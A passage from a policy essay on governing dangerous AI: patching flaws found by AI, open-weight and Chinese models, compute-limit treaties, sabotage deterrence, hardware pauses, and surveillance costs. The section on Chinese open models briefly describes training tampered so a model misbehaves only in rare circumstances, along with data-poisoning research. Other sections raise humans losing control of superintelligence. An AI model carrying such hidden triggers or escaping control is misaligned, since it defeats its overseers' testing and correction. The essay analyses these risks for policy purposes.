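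Finding flaws has also become much faster than fixing them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes a critical review by VulnCheck of Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI. The review counted 217 flaws marked as fixed, only about 4% of the total, and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Some of the reports were probably recent, and maintainers may have fixed some flaws without anyone updating the list, but the gap is too large for that to be very reassuring. A volunteer who receives fifty accurate reports in a week still has to check each one, write a fix and make sure it doesn't break anything.

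Hurried repairs can also cause problems, and Johnson mentions US outages that seem to be partly the result of widespread patching of flaws found by AI. Some old industrial machines can't be patched at all. In ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*, Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, blames decades of doing "tech on the cheap". The British government has announced £60 million for the first phase of a national "Cyber Shield" and £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses across the economy. These are central bodies, but their job is to help many separate organisations defend themselves.

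### The case for resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that governments should prioritise resilience over non-proliferation. Resilience here means society's ability to limit harm and recover from it, whoever has the technology. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, which would give institutions time to adapt.

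Narayanan and Kapoor first object that non-proliferation is hard to enforce. The knowledge needed to build a given model is widespread and the cost of training one keeps falling, so an authority would have to watch more and more people to keep the model scarce. If it succeeded, a few companies would control the models that everyone else relied on, and one weakness in a popular model could affect all of its users. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that a model is often the wrong place to stop misuse, because it lacks context. An email asking someone to update a password might be fraudulent or routine, and an email provider that can check the sender and the link is in a better position to judge. In cybersecurity, they expect tools that find flaws automatically to help defenders on balance, since a software company can use them before it releases a program.

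Tom Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reaches a similar conclusion based on the progress of open models. He calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to prepare for a world in which everyone can run a model like Mythos at home.

Both arguments are strong against permanent restriction but weaker against a delay of several months, which is all that Project Glasswing offers for any given level of ability. AISI's measurements suggest that such a delay is achievable. The expectation of gradual adoption also fits defenders better than attackers, because a hospital has to test new software, train staff and find the money, while a criminal can start using a new model the day it appears. Software companies can search their code for flaws before release, as Narayanan and Kapoor say, but that doesn't repair the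 old code already running in factories and hospitals. Resilience has the same problem as Buterin's defensive technologies, because a company that neglects its security doesn't suffer all of the harm when criminals use its machines to attack others.

Supporters of open models have reason to be suspicious of the companies that argue for restriction. The Batch's *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier, Muse Spark 1.1 Undercuts Competitors* says a few leading laboratories portray open models as the danger and their own closed models as the defence. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with cheap open models, so a general ban would benefit them. But a commercial motive doesn't make their warnings false, and AISI, which sells no models, agrees that publishing a highly capable hacking model creates a permanent risk. As a compromise, CFG's *Beyond the binary* proposes deciding case by case among several levels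 of openness, with each release depending on evidence that it is safe enough.

### The case against Chinese open models

Another argument is about who supplies open models. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two US House committees published a report on the use of Chinese open-weight models by American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor. The companies like the models because they are cheap, effective and easy to adapt. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the chairmen call the trend a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models as an alternative.

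Defenders of the Chinese models can answer that a downloaded model differs from a Chinese company's phone network or cloud service, because a business can run it on its own servers without sending anything to China, and nobody in China can switch it off. The ban would also not stop criminals and foreign spies from using the same models. Russian hackers already adapt open models for their own purposes, according to the NCSC. The ban could even weaken some defences if American companies lost access to cheap models for checking their software.

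Running a model privately still carries risks. Somebody could tamper with the model's training so that it behaves badly only in rare circumstances, which ordinary testing might never reveal. AISI's research with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggests that corrupting a model through its training data may be easier than people had believed. A company can also come to depend on future versions, even if it can keep the present one for ever.

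The chairmen's remedy is fairly narrow, since Airbnb could keep using a Chinese model for work unrelated to government contracts or sensitive infrastructure. Such a rule makes sense for systems in which a hidden defect would be disastrous, but officials would have to work out which model a contractor's software was built on, and the contractor might not know. Replacing Chinese open models with American ones would address the risk of tampering but not the risk of misuse, because a criminal can download an American model just as easily.

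### When a head start is worth having

The value of a few months' delay depends mainly on how fast defenders can use them. Suppose that early access reveals the serious flaws that attackers would later find, and that maintainers and users together fix half of the remaining ones every h months. After a head start of L months, the share fixed is

1 − (1/2)^(L/h).

With a head start of five months, defenders who halve the number of unfixed flaws every two months fix about 82% of them before attackers get a similar model. If each halving takes a year, they fix only 25%. The result depends on the ratio of the head start (L) to the halving time (h), so fixing flaws twice as fast has the same effect as doubling the head start. Few developers can add five months to their lead, but many organisations could install patches faster.

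The real figures will vary widely between systems. Browsers and phones mostly update themselves, so the companies in Project Glasswing could protect their users quickly once they had written the patches. Small free-software projects may need money and extra programmers more than another list of flaws. The calculation also leaves out flaws in new code and flaws that only a later, better model can find, so defenders need a new head start each time models become much more capable.

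Restricting access temporarily has a clear advantage over immediate publication because a developer can release weights later but can't take them back. Delay is most worthwhile when a new model is much better than anything attackers have, when its first users can repair software for many other people, and when the developer keeps giving more defenders access as patches are released. It is worth little when an equally good open model already exists, because the restriction then mostly inconveniences honest users. Delay also doesn't protect machines that will never be patched. The NCSC advises owners to replace those machines or take them off the internet, and to assume in the meantime that someone may already have broken in.

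## Proposals for worldwide control of AI development

Chip controls and restricted access leave the leading American developers free to train stronger models. Several proposals would limit training itself. They are mainly meant to address the risks of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task. Humans might lose control of such a system, or whoever did control it might dominate everyone else.

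A developer that slows down alone mostly helps its rivals. Axios's *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by continuing, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both stopped. Countries have the same problem. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). If both countries paused, developers elsewhere would probably catch up within a couple of years.

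On 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day, including that of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026), and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to the work.

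The letter is not binding. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The White House has since backed a voluntary accord with AI companies and taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

The four designs below differ mainly in who would have the power to stop a project. Scher and colleagues wrote the treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit.

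| Design | What it controls | Who decides | How cheating comes to light | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | Training runs, chip clusters and some AI research | The United States and China, by consensus | Chip register, inspectors, spies and whistleblowers | Sanctions, then sabotage or military force |
| Deterrence by sabotage | Rival bids for superintelligence, and terrorists' access to chips | Each major power for itself | Espionage, perhaps inspections | Cyberattacks, then possibly strikes on data centres |
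| Buterin's hardware pause | Industrial AI chips everywhere | Three international bodies, which must all sign | Chip registration and location checks | Chips without current signatures stop working |
| Amodei's plan | Advanced models at American companies | Congress and regulators | Audits, and evaluators inside companies | Power to block training or use |

### A treaty with limits on training

The MIRI draft measures the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no approval. Between 10^22 and 10^24, inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing at the site, and the developer could use only listed methods. Larger runs would be illegal. DeepSeek's 2024 model V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, three times the limit. Between 50 and 100 models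 had passed the limit by mid-2025. People could keep using those models but could not train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP.

A limit on hardware supports the limit on training. Within 120 days, owners would have to place any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) in a declared facility open to inspectors. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so a smaller secret cluster would be too slow to be very useful. Each country would keep a register of its chips, much like the IAEA's accounts of uranium. It would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Even broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors had certified their destruction.

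Intelligence agencies could probably find data centres as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Below that size, the treaty relies on each country's own police and sales records, and a government that wanted to hide chips would control both. Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips equivalent to about 40,000 clusters of 16 H100s were smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

The draft also lets countries request challenge inspections of suspected sites, with access within 24 hours. But an inspection needs the consensus of an executive council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could veto a search of its own territory. An accused state has no such veto under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The draft partly makes up for this by having the two powers run their own intelligence operations and by offering asylum to whistleblowers.

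If sanctions failed, members could seize chips, sabotage a project or bomb a data centre, and other members would agree not to retaliate. A country could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. This requirement is meant to prevent a repeat of North Korea's exit from the NPT. It might work against a small country, but nobody could easily make the United States or China comply.

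*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar "pause button" that relies more on the chips themselves. A chip might stop after a set number of operations, need a renewed licence to continue, or connect only to a fixed group of other chips. Governments would also track chips from factory to user and could limit how many chips factories make. Most of these mechanisms come from earlier MIRI research, so the two proposals do not independently support each other. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that some of the hardware is not ready.

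### How fast a compute limit erodes

Both proposals limit compute because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. The weakness of this approach is that researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. If the compute needed today is C, and the requirement halves every h years, then after t years it is

C × (1/2)^(t/h).

Suppose the compute needed for a given AI ability halves every year, and ten sites in the world have enough today. After five years, the threshold must fall to 1/32 of its original level to cover the same ability. If the number of sites above a given size is inversely proportional to that size, inspectors would then have to watch 320 sites. New chips would raise the number further.

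The real rate is probably faster. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the requirement falls threefold each year, which means it halves about every seven and a half months. Over five years the threshold would have to fall to 1/243 of its original level, and the ten sites would become about 2,400. These figures are very uncertain, because Ho and colleagues' 95% range for the halving time was roughly 5 to 14 months. Across that range, the threshold after five years would be anywhere from 1/20 to 1/4,000 of its original level. Their data cover language models from 2012 to 2023 and measure how well the models predict text, so the rate for other abilities, such as hacking, could be quite different.

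Algorithmic progress also comes in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about sevenfold, equivalent to nearly two years of average progress.

If training methods became three times as efficient each year, then after two years 16 H100s could train the equivalent of today's 10^24 FLOP model in about 80 days instead of two years. This is why the MIRI draft also bans research into better training methods. Inspectors would interview researchers, monitor where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, which makes this more practical than it sounds, but around 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. Interviews would also miss research that AI systems did themselves.

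Al Ramiah and colleagues would instead have an expert panel lower the threshold whenever a model matched an earlier one while using less compute. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the treaty's technical body could lower it immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both powers agreed to it. Each reduction would bring more people under the rules.

The supercomputer controls of the 1990s had to deal only with the rising power of ordinary computers. With AI, the compute needed for a dangerous model is also falling. Once cheap hardware can supply that much compute, no compute threshold can separate dangerous projects from ordinary computing. A successful research ban would delay that point. Without one, a treaty based on compute thresholds might work for only a few years.

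### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect a voluntary moratorium to fail because armed forces want the abilities it would forbid. They also reject a race for monopoly, because rivals would try to stop any one country from winning. They think the threat of sabotage can restrain states instead. If a state tried to build superintelligence to dominate the others, or risked losing control of it, other states would sabotage the project before it finished. A state that expects this has little reason to try. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

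Sabotage would start with spies reading a developer's messages. Insiders or hackers would then covertly corrupt the training to make the model worse. If this failed, the attackers could openly disrupt the data centre's cooling or power and, as a last resort, bomb the site. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make these steps clear to each other in advance and to build data centres far from cities. They also want inspections, so that nobody attacks a site that only runs chatbots. Building a data centre underground would take three to five times as long, and rivals could sabotage the construction.

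MAIM's main attraction is that it needs no treaty. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that it works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it. The paper also warns that cyberattacks may do too little damage and that threats could escalate to nuclear war. Unlike a nuclear attack, a training run gives no clear signal that it has become intolerable, so two governments could easily disagree about whether one of them had reached that point.

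Bombing may also fail to destroy the assets a project needs to continue, as it may have failed to destroy Iran's enriched uranium. A model's weights are much easier to move than uranium, so a developer could resume training elsewhere from a saved copy. The developer would still need thousands of chips, so an attack could delay a project without ending it.

Threats do little to deter terrorists, so Hendrycks and colleagues would keep AI chips out of their hands. Sellers would record every sale and resale, inspectors would visit buyers, and chips would stop working unless they were regularly reauthorised. Companies would protect model weights against theft by terrorists but not by other superpowers. Hendrycks and colleagues think protecting them against superpowers would take years and drive out the many Chinese researchers on whom American companies depend. They also hope the United States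 and China will agree not to publish the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist.

### A pause that needs three signatures

Buterin would reserve a pause for a moment of serious danger. He thinks cutting the world's compute by 90 to 99% for one or two years could give people time to prepare. To make this possible, his 2025 essay suggests building a security chip into industrial AI hardware but not into consumer devices. The hardware would run only if three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, all provided signatures every week.

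The same signatures would work for every chip, so the three bodies could not shut down one country's data centres while keeping another's running. A pause would also cut off AI services in each body's own country. This would help prevent favouritism, though a government might still secretly disable the security chips in its own machines.

Requiring every signature also makes unplanned shutdowns more likely. Suppose each of the three bodies has a one in 1,000 chance of failing to sign in a given week because of a dispute, an error or a cyberattack. A year requires 156 signatures, so the chance of at least one unplanned shutdown is 1 − 0.999^156, or about 14%. If any two signatures were enough, the chance would be less than 0.02%, but two bodies could then overrule a third that wanted a pause.

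Algorithmic progress limits how long the pause would be useful. If algorithms kept improving threefold each year, researchers would make up for a 90% cut in compute in about two years and a 99% cut in about four. It would probably take longer, because researchers also need compute for their experiments.

### Proposals for American law

Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not get ahead, that AI has great benefits, and that developers can build it safely. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) instead proposes five principles for American law.

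Companies would assess the risks of advanced models before training them, using them internally or selling them. Government agencies or licensed private testers would examine the models, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Independent evaluators inside each company would have about as much access as employees. The government could block training or use if a model's abilities passed certain limits without matching improvements in safety. A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The delay is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human input.

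The waiting period would matter most if AI development became very fast. If each generation of models takes six months to build, a 90-day wait lengthens the cycle by half. If AI help cuts the building time to one month, the same wait makes the cycle four times as long. But a 60-day wait would still allow up to six generations a year. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI similarly objects in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

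Anthropic has started to follow parts of the plan. It has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and intends to try a 14-day wait, much shorter than the one Amodei wants the law to require. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, likes many of the proposals but doubts that the company will back them. He says the only federal bill Anthropic has supported would have limited the government's power to block dangerous models. Zvi Mowshowitz worries in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a reluctant company could technically comply with the rules without serving their purpose.

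*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Individuals could face 20 years in prison and companies a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as forced dissolution. The bill would also make it American policy to seek a worldwide ban.

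The bill defines superintelligence to include any system that can match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". MIRI's definition is much stricter, requiring an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A court might decide that some existing models meet the bill's definition.

Neither American proposal is law. Sanders and Casar introduced their bill in September 2026, and it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). It will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Democrats will then control both chambers (Stanton, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, 2026). 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* gives them 56 Senate seats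 and at least 250 in the House. Overriding a veto by Trump takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so even if every Democrat agreed, supporters would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Narrower measures, such as protection for whistleblowers, have a better chance.

### Which checks exist now

Most of the checks that could begin soon rely on people, satellites and paperwork. The least intrusive checks depend on hardware that manufacturers have not yet built or proven secure.

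| Step | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Finding very large data centres by satellite and power use | Possible now |
| Outside tests before a model's release | Common at leading companies, but not required by federal law |
| Evaluators inside companies | Started at Anthropic, with less than full employee access so far |
| Chip location checks | Optional Nvidia software; a compulsory system is before Congress |
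| Worldwide chip register and data-centre inspectors | Design only, though nuclear inspection is a model for it |
| Remote proof of what a chip is computing | Under research |
| Chips with built-in compute limits or weekly signatures | Design only |
| AI inspectors that report violations without revealing secrets | Speculative |

Relying on a 2024 estimate, Scher and colleagues expect secure remote monitoring of chips to take two to five years to develop. Weaker versions might be ready within months. Until then, inspectors would need continuing physical access to the machines, which governments with military AI projects are likely to resist.

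### How the designs meet the three conditions

AI chips are a chokepoint today, and all of the designs except Amodei's depend on them directly. His plan regulates companies instead, but he also wants tighter export controls to give American developers room to slow down. The treaty and the hardware pause are the most vulnerable if this chokepoint weakens. Deterrence could work for longer, since spies can look for people and plans as well as chips, but they would have more and more projects to find.

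Amodei's plan best meets the condition of having few players to control, because a handful of American companies build the most advanced closed models, but it has no direct authority over foreign companies. The treaty starts with two governments but eventually has to cover every country, and the research ban applies to thousands of individuals. Buterin's plan needs the cooperation of the few firms that make AI chips and some way to deal with the millions of chips already in use.

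Unlike CoCom, none of these designs has a single adversary. Under the treaty, the United States and China are the main enforcers and also the main suspects. MAIM gives each power a known rival, which makes spying easier, but that rival can retaliate. Its chip controls target terrorists whom nobody can name in advance. Buterin's hardware pause deliberately treats everyone alike. Judged by these conditions, domestic law looks the easiest to enforce and the treaty the hardest, though only the treaty and the hardware pause would directly stop dangerous training everywhere.

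### Could the controllers entrench their own power?

The main objection to a worldwide regime is that whoever runs it could use it to stay in power. Under the MIRI draft, the two founding council members could amend the treaty without other countries' consent, veto changes to the rules, and decide who joined the council. The treaty has no end date. Officials could approve a friendly company's "medical" training run and refuse a competitor's, and a government could use the monitoring of researchers to harass dissidents.

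Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty creates some of these risks but argue that the present course is worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. Under the treaty, nobody, including the council, would have a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues would also keep officials' powers narrow and make their decisions public.

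This reply is strong if superintelligence is likely soon and would obey its owners. If superintelligence is decades away, the treaty would create a powerful authority long before the concentration of power it is meant to prevent could occur. If superintelligence would obey nobody, the case for the treaty rests on human survival, and the comparison with a company's owners matters less. The reply also compares the treaty only with uncontrolled development. Amodei's plan would restrain companies without giving two governments authority over the world's computing, though it would still leave the leading companies with very powerful systems.

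In the arithmetic at the start, p is the chance that each developer causes a disaster, and q is the chance that the authority itself causes one. Supporters of a treaty think p is high enough to justify a considerable q, though nobody has measured either. Dividing authority between two rival powers lowers q, because each has less room for abuse when it needs the other's consent. But the two might collude against everyone else, and either could use its veto to block inspections as well as abuses.

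### Private governance

Dean Ball, an American policy writer who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, proposed a more distributed system in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would license private bodies to write safety standards and certify developers. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those that met the standards would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misused their models. If a body was negligent, the government could revoke its licence, and every developer it had certified would lose that protection.

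Under Ball's plan, several private bodies could try different standards and revise them faster than Congress could pass laws. No single office would decide who may build AI, so a bad decision by one body would do less damage. The plan also needs no agreement with China and no register of the world's chips.

The certification proposal's weakest point is that developers could choose the most lenient certifier. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, because the banks that created risky securities paid the agencies to rate them. The government could punish a lax certifier, but it would need enough experts to recognise one, and by then a dangerous model might already be in use. Amodei rejects the proposal's central bargain, arguing that obeying safety rules should not protect a company from liability. His plan also allows for private testers,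 but it would require companies to undergo their tests.

Ball's system would cover only developers who chose to join, and a foreign laboratory or a secret military project would have little reason to join. The system seems well suited to reducing fraud and other common kinds of misuse, where certifiers can learn from many small failures. It would offer much less protection against a disaster that one developer outside the system could cause.

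## What control costs: surveillance, administration and bureaucratic growth

An authority that decides who may have a technology has to watch people, process paperwork and employ officials. How much of each it needs depends largely on the chokepoint. For nuclear weapons, the chokepoint is nuclear material. The IAEA spends about €171 million a year checking this material worldwide, and most people never meet an inspector. If a dangerous technology needed no special material, the authority would have to watch people instead.

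### Universal surveillance and its price

Bostrom describes a hypothetical surveillance scheme he calls the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone would wear a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. Software would analyse the video and sound in real time. If something looked suspicious, an official at a monitoring station would watch the feed and could question the wearer or send a drone or the police. People could take off the tag only in places with enough other sensors. The software would blur intimate body parts, and other monitors would watch the officials. Bostrom gave the device a deliberately Orwellian name, the "freedom tag", as a reminder of how else a government might use it.

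Bostrom calculates that monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of world output if the price fell to about $140 per person a year. For eight billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. He doesn't estimate what the scheme would cost, but he thinks it would probably save money at that price, because it could nearly eliminate many kinds of crime and so reduce spending on police, courts and prisons.

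Cameras and data storage keep getting cheaper, but human reviewers don't. If the software wrongly flagged just one minute of footage per person per day, almost 17 million officials would have to work eight-hour shifts every day to watch it. Better software would reduce that number, but false alarms are very hard to avoid when real plotters are so rare.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose that a test for plotters is 99.9% accurate, meaning that it flags 99.9% of plotters and clears 99.9% of innocent people. If officials apply it to eight billion people, of whom 1,000 are plotters, it flags 999 plotters and about eight million innocents. Only about one flagged person in 8,000 is a plotter. In general, the share of flagged people who are plotters is

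sb / (sb + f(1 − b)),

where b is the share of plotters in the population, s is the share of plotters whom the test flags, and f is the share of innocents whom it flags. Here b is one in eight million, so even a tiny f produces far more false alarms than real ones.

Officials could test the flagged people again. If the second test were equally accurate and its errors were unrelated to those of the first, about 8,000 innocent people and 998 plotters would remain. A third such test would leave about eight innocent people. But real errors tend to repeat. Every test may flag a chemistry teacher who keeps solvents at home, for example.

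Continuous monitoring also gives the software many chances to be wrong about the same person. If the 0.1% error rate applied to each day, the software would flag eight million innocent people a day, and about 31% of people would be falsely flagged at least once in a year.

Bostrom suggests that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 1,000 plotters, that would be 100,000 innocent prisoners. Even keeping to that ratio would require the test's false-alarm rate to be one-eightieth of 0.1%.

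Screening produces far fewer false alarms when a chokepoint narrows the group to be tested. Sotos counted about 180,000 people who had published often on genetic techniques. One round of the same test on that group would flag about 180 innocent people, few enough to interview. It would miss every plotter outside the group, so narrowing the search helps only if the technology requires specialists.

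### Bulk telephone records

In late 2001, after the September 11 attacks, the NSA began collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk. The records showed which numbers were in contact, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed the programme in June 2013, and thirteen senators asked the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, to investigate. Its *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) drew on classified briefings and documents, and on a demonstration at the NSA.

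The board's chairman summarised its findings for Congress in *Statement of David Medine* (2014). An NSA analyst started with a phone number that a senior official reasonably suspected was linked to terrorism. The analyst could then retrieve every number in contact with it, those numbers' contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. If each number had 100 contacts and none overlapped, these three steps would reach about a million numbers. The board wanted to limit searches to two steps, which would reach about 10,000.

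The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years it had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. It mostly duplicated the FBI's work. It sometimes helped to show that a foreign plot had no American connection, but the board doubted that this justified collecting everyone's records. The board recommended ending the programme, although two of its five members disagreed.

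This is good evidence about one programme, because the investigators had access to secret files and the government had a strong incentive to show them its successes. It is weaker evidence about Bostrom's tags, which would record far more than telephone calls. Deterrence probably added little unseen benefit, since a secret programme can't deter people who don't know about it.

The board also saw no sign that the NSA had deliberately misused the records. It worried more about what a later government might do with them, and about people avoiding lawful contacts they wanted to keep private. There is some evidence of such avoidance. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney reported in 2016 that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by about a fifth after Snowden's disclosures, though he could not ask readers why.

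### Monitoring that reveals less

Peterson and colleagues compare three styles of monitoring. They think surveillance from above, as in Bostrom's scheme, tends to lead to abuse. Mutual watching, which the writer David Brin proposed in *The Transparent Society* (1998), lets citizens observe officials as closely as officials observe them. This could restrain officials but would destroy everyone's privacy. Peterson and colleagues prefer confined monitoring, their network of automatic monitors that normally keep data hidden from people, but they admit it would be hard to build.

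One early attempt was ThinThread, a system that the NSA official William Binney started. It filtered communications automatically and encrypted data about individuals. Analysts could decrypt the data only if a judge found probable cause to link the person to a serious crime. These protections depended on the NSA choosing to keep them. The agency cancelled ThinThread shortly before the September 2001 attacks and eventually replaced it with a similar system that lacked the filtering and encryption.

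Nielsen asks whether "provably beneficial surveillance" could suppress catastrophic risks while leaving people at least as free as they are now. By "provably" he means mathematical proof where possible and very strong practical safeguards elsewhere. He sees plenty of room for improvement because most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight or competition, and have rarely divided the work among bodies with different motives. This is a research question, and he has not designed such a system.

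Some of the components exist. Secret sharing, for example, lets an agency split a decryption key among five organisations so that any three can rebuild it but any two learn nothing about it. Other cryptographic methods can check whether an item is on a list without revealing the item or the rest of the list, which suits DNA screening.

Apple designed a consumer system along these lines in 2021. It would have compared photographs users uploaded to iCloud with known images of child abuse, and Apple could have decrypted the matches only after an account had about 30 of them. Within weeks, researchers made harmless images that the matching software confused with other pictures. Critics also feared that governments would demand searches for other material, and Apple abandoned the plan in 2022.

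Apple's system had a list of known images to match, but a new plot may resemble nothing on any list. Recognising such a plot would require software that can tell a dangerous experiment from an ordinary one, and computing on encrypted video is still far slower than on ordinary video. Confined monitoring is therefore practical today for narrow checks on listed items, but not for watching everyone's behaviour. It also still exposes an innocent person's data with every false alarm.

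### Rules on dangerous pathogens

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and links to a white supremacist group, ordered plague bacteria using a false letterhead. No law prohibited anyone from acquiring them. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?*, recounts that police later found three unopened vials in his car. Congress responded by regulating transfers of listed pathogens. After anthrax spores sent through the post killed five people in 2001, Congress extended the rules to possession and required laboratories to register and staff to undergo background checks. By the end of 2012, more than 400 facilities had registered and officials had approved over 13,000 people.

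In *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) tried to measure how these laws had affected research. They compared papers published on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002, with *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium not covered by the rules, as a control. The number of papers on the regulated pathogens rose because funding rose sharply, but the number per million dollars fell.

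| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | −82% |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | −57% |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | −35% |

Dias and colleagues concluded that research on the regulated pathogens, anthrax and Ebola, had become roughly two to five times as expensive. But research on *Klebsiella*, which faced no new rules, also became about 1.5 times as expensive. If the same general trend affected anthrax and Ebola research, dividing it out leaves an increase by a factor of about 3.7 for anthrax and 1.5 for Ebola.

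Even those figures may overstate the effect of the rules. The government spent heavily on this field after 2001, and some of the money may have gone to expensive animal experiments or projects that would take years to produce a paper, which a comparison with one control organism can't correct for. The number of papers also doesn't measure how useful they were. The study found more organisations and more new researchers working on these pathogens after 2002, although researchers left the field faster than before.

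Interviews suggest that the rules caused at least part of the increase. In Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, said researchers had to report precise volumes even when they moved samples between containers in the same laboratory. Lisa Hensley, an army virologist, said it took her about a month to get clearance to enter a high-security laboratory in 1998, but new staff now needed six to nine months before they could start training in a less secure one. Some of that delay came from rules the army had added.

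The benefit is harder to measure. Laboratories reported no thefts of listed pathogens between 2004 and 2010, and only one confirmed loss in 3,412 transfers. However, nobody knows how many thefts there would have been without the rules. Many of the listed organisms also live in nature, where a trained person could collect them. The FBI traced the anthrax used in the 2001 attacks to a federal laboratory, and background checks offer limited protection against people who have already passed them. Still, Morse cites a survey in which 93.4% of researchers agreed that the government should regulate these pathogens, so most of them seem to object to how the rules work rather than to regulation itself.

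### The cost of secrecy

Controlling knowledge also creates administrative burdens. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it is created, even if a physicist works it out alone at home, and it stays secret until the government declassifies it. In 1979 the government used this law to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb that its author had based on public sources and interviews. It dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published similar information.

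No official figure separates the cost of nuclear secrecy from that of the rest of the classification system, which also covers military plans and intelligence. The US government spent $10.17 billion on the whole system in fiscal year 2010, and industry spent another $1.25 billion, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2011). The official estimate for 2017 was $18.39 billion (infoDOCKET, *NARA's Information Security Oversight Office Releases Annual Report to the President*, 2018). FCW's *Why it's time for a major tech overhaul of the classification system* (2018) adds $1.5 billion for contractors, for a total of nearly $20 billion.

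The government's share rose by about 80% in seven years, before inflation. But these figures are estimates and may not cover the same agencies each year. In 2009 the Federation of American Scientists complained that several intelligence agencies had classified their own secrecy costs. More recent figures should also be treated with caution, since ClearanceJobs calls the spending numbers in the official report for 2024 volatile.

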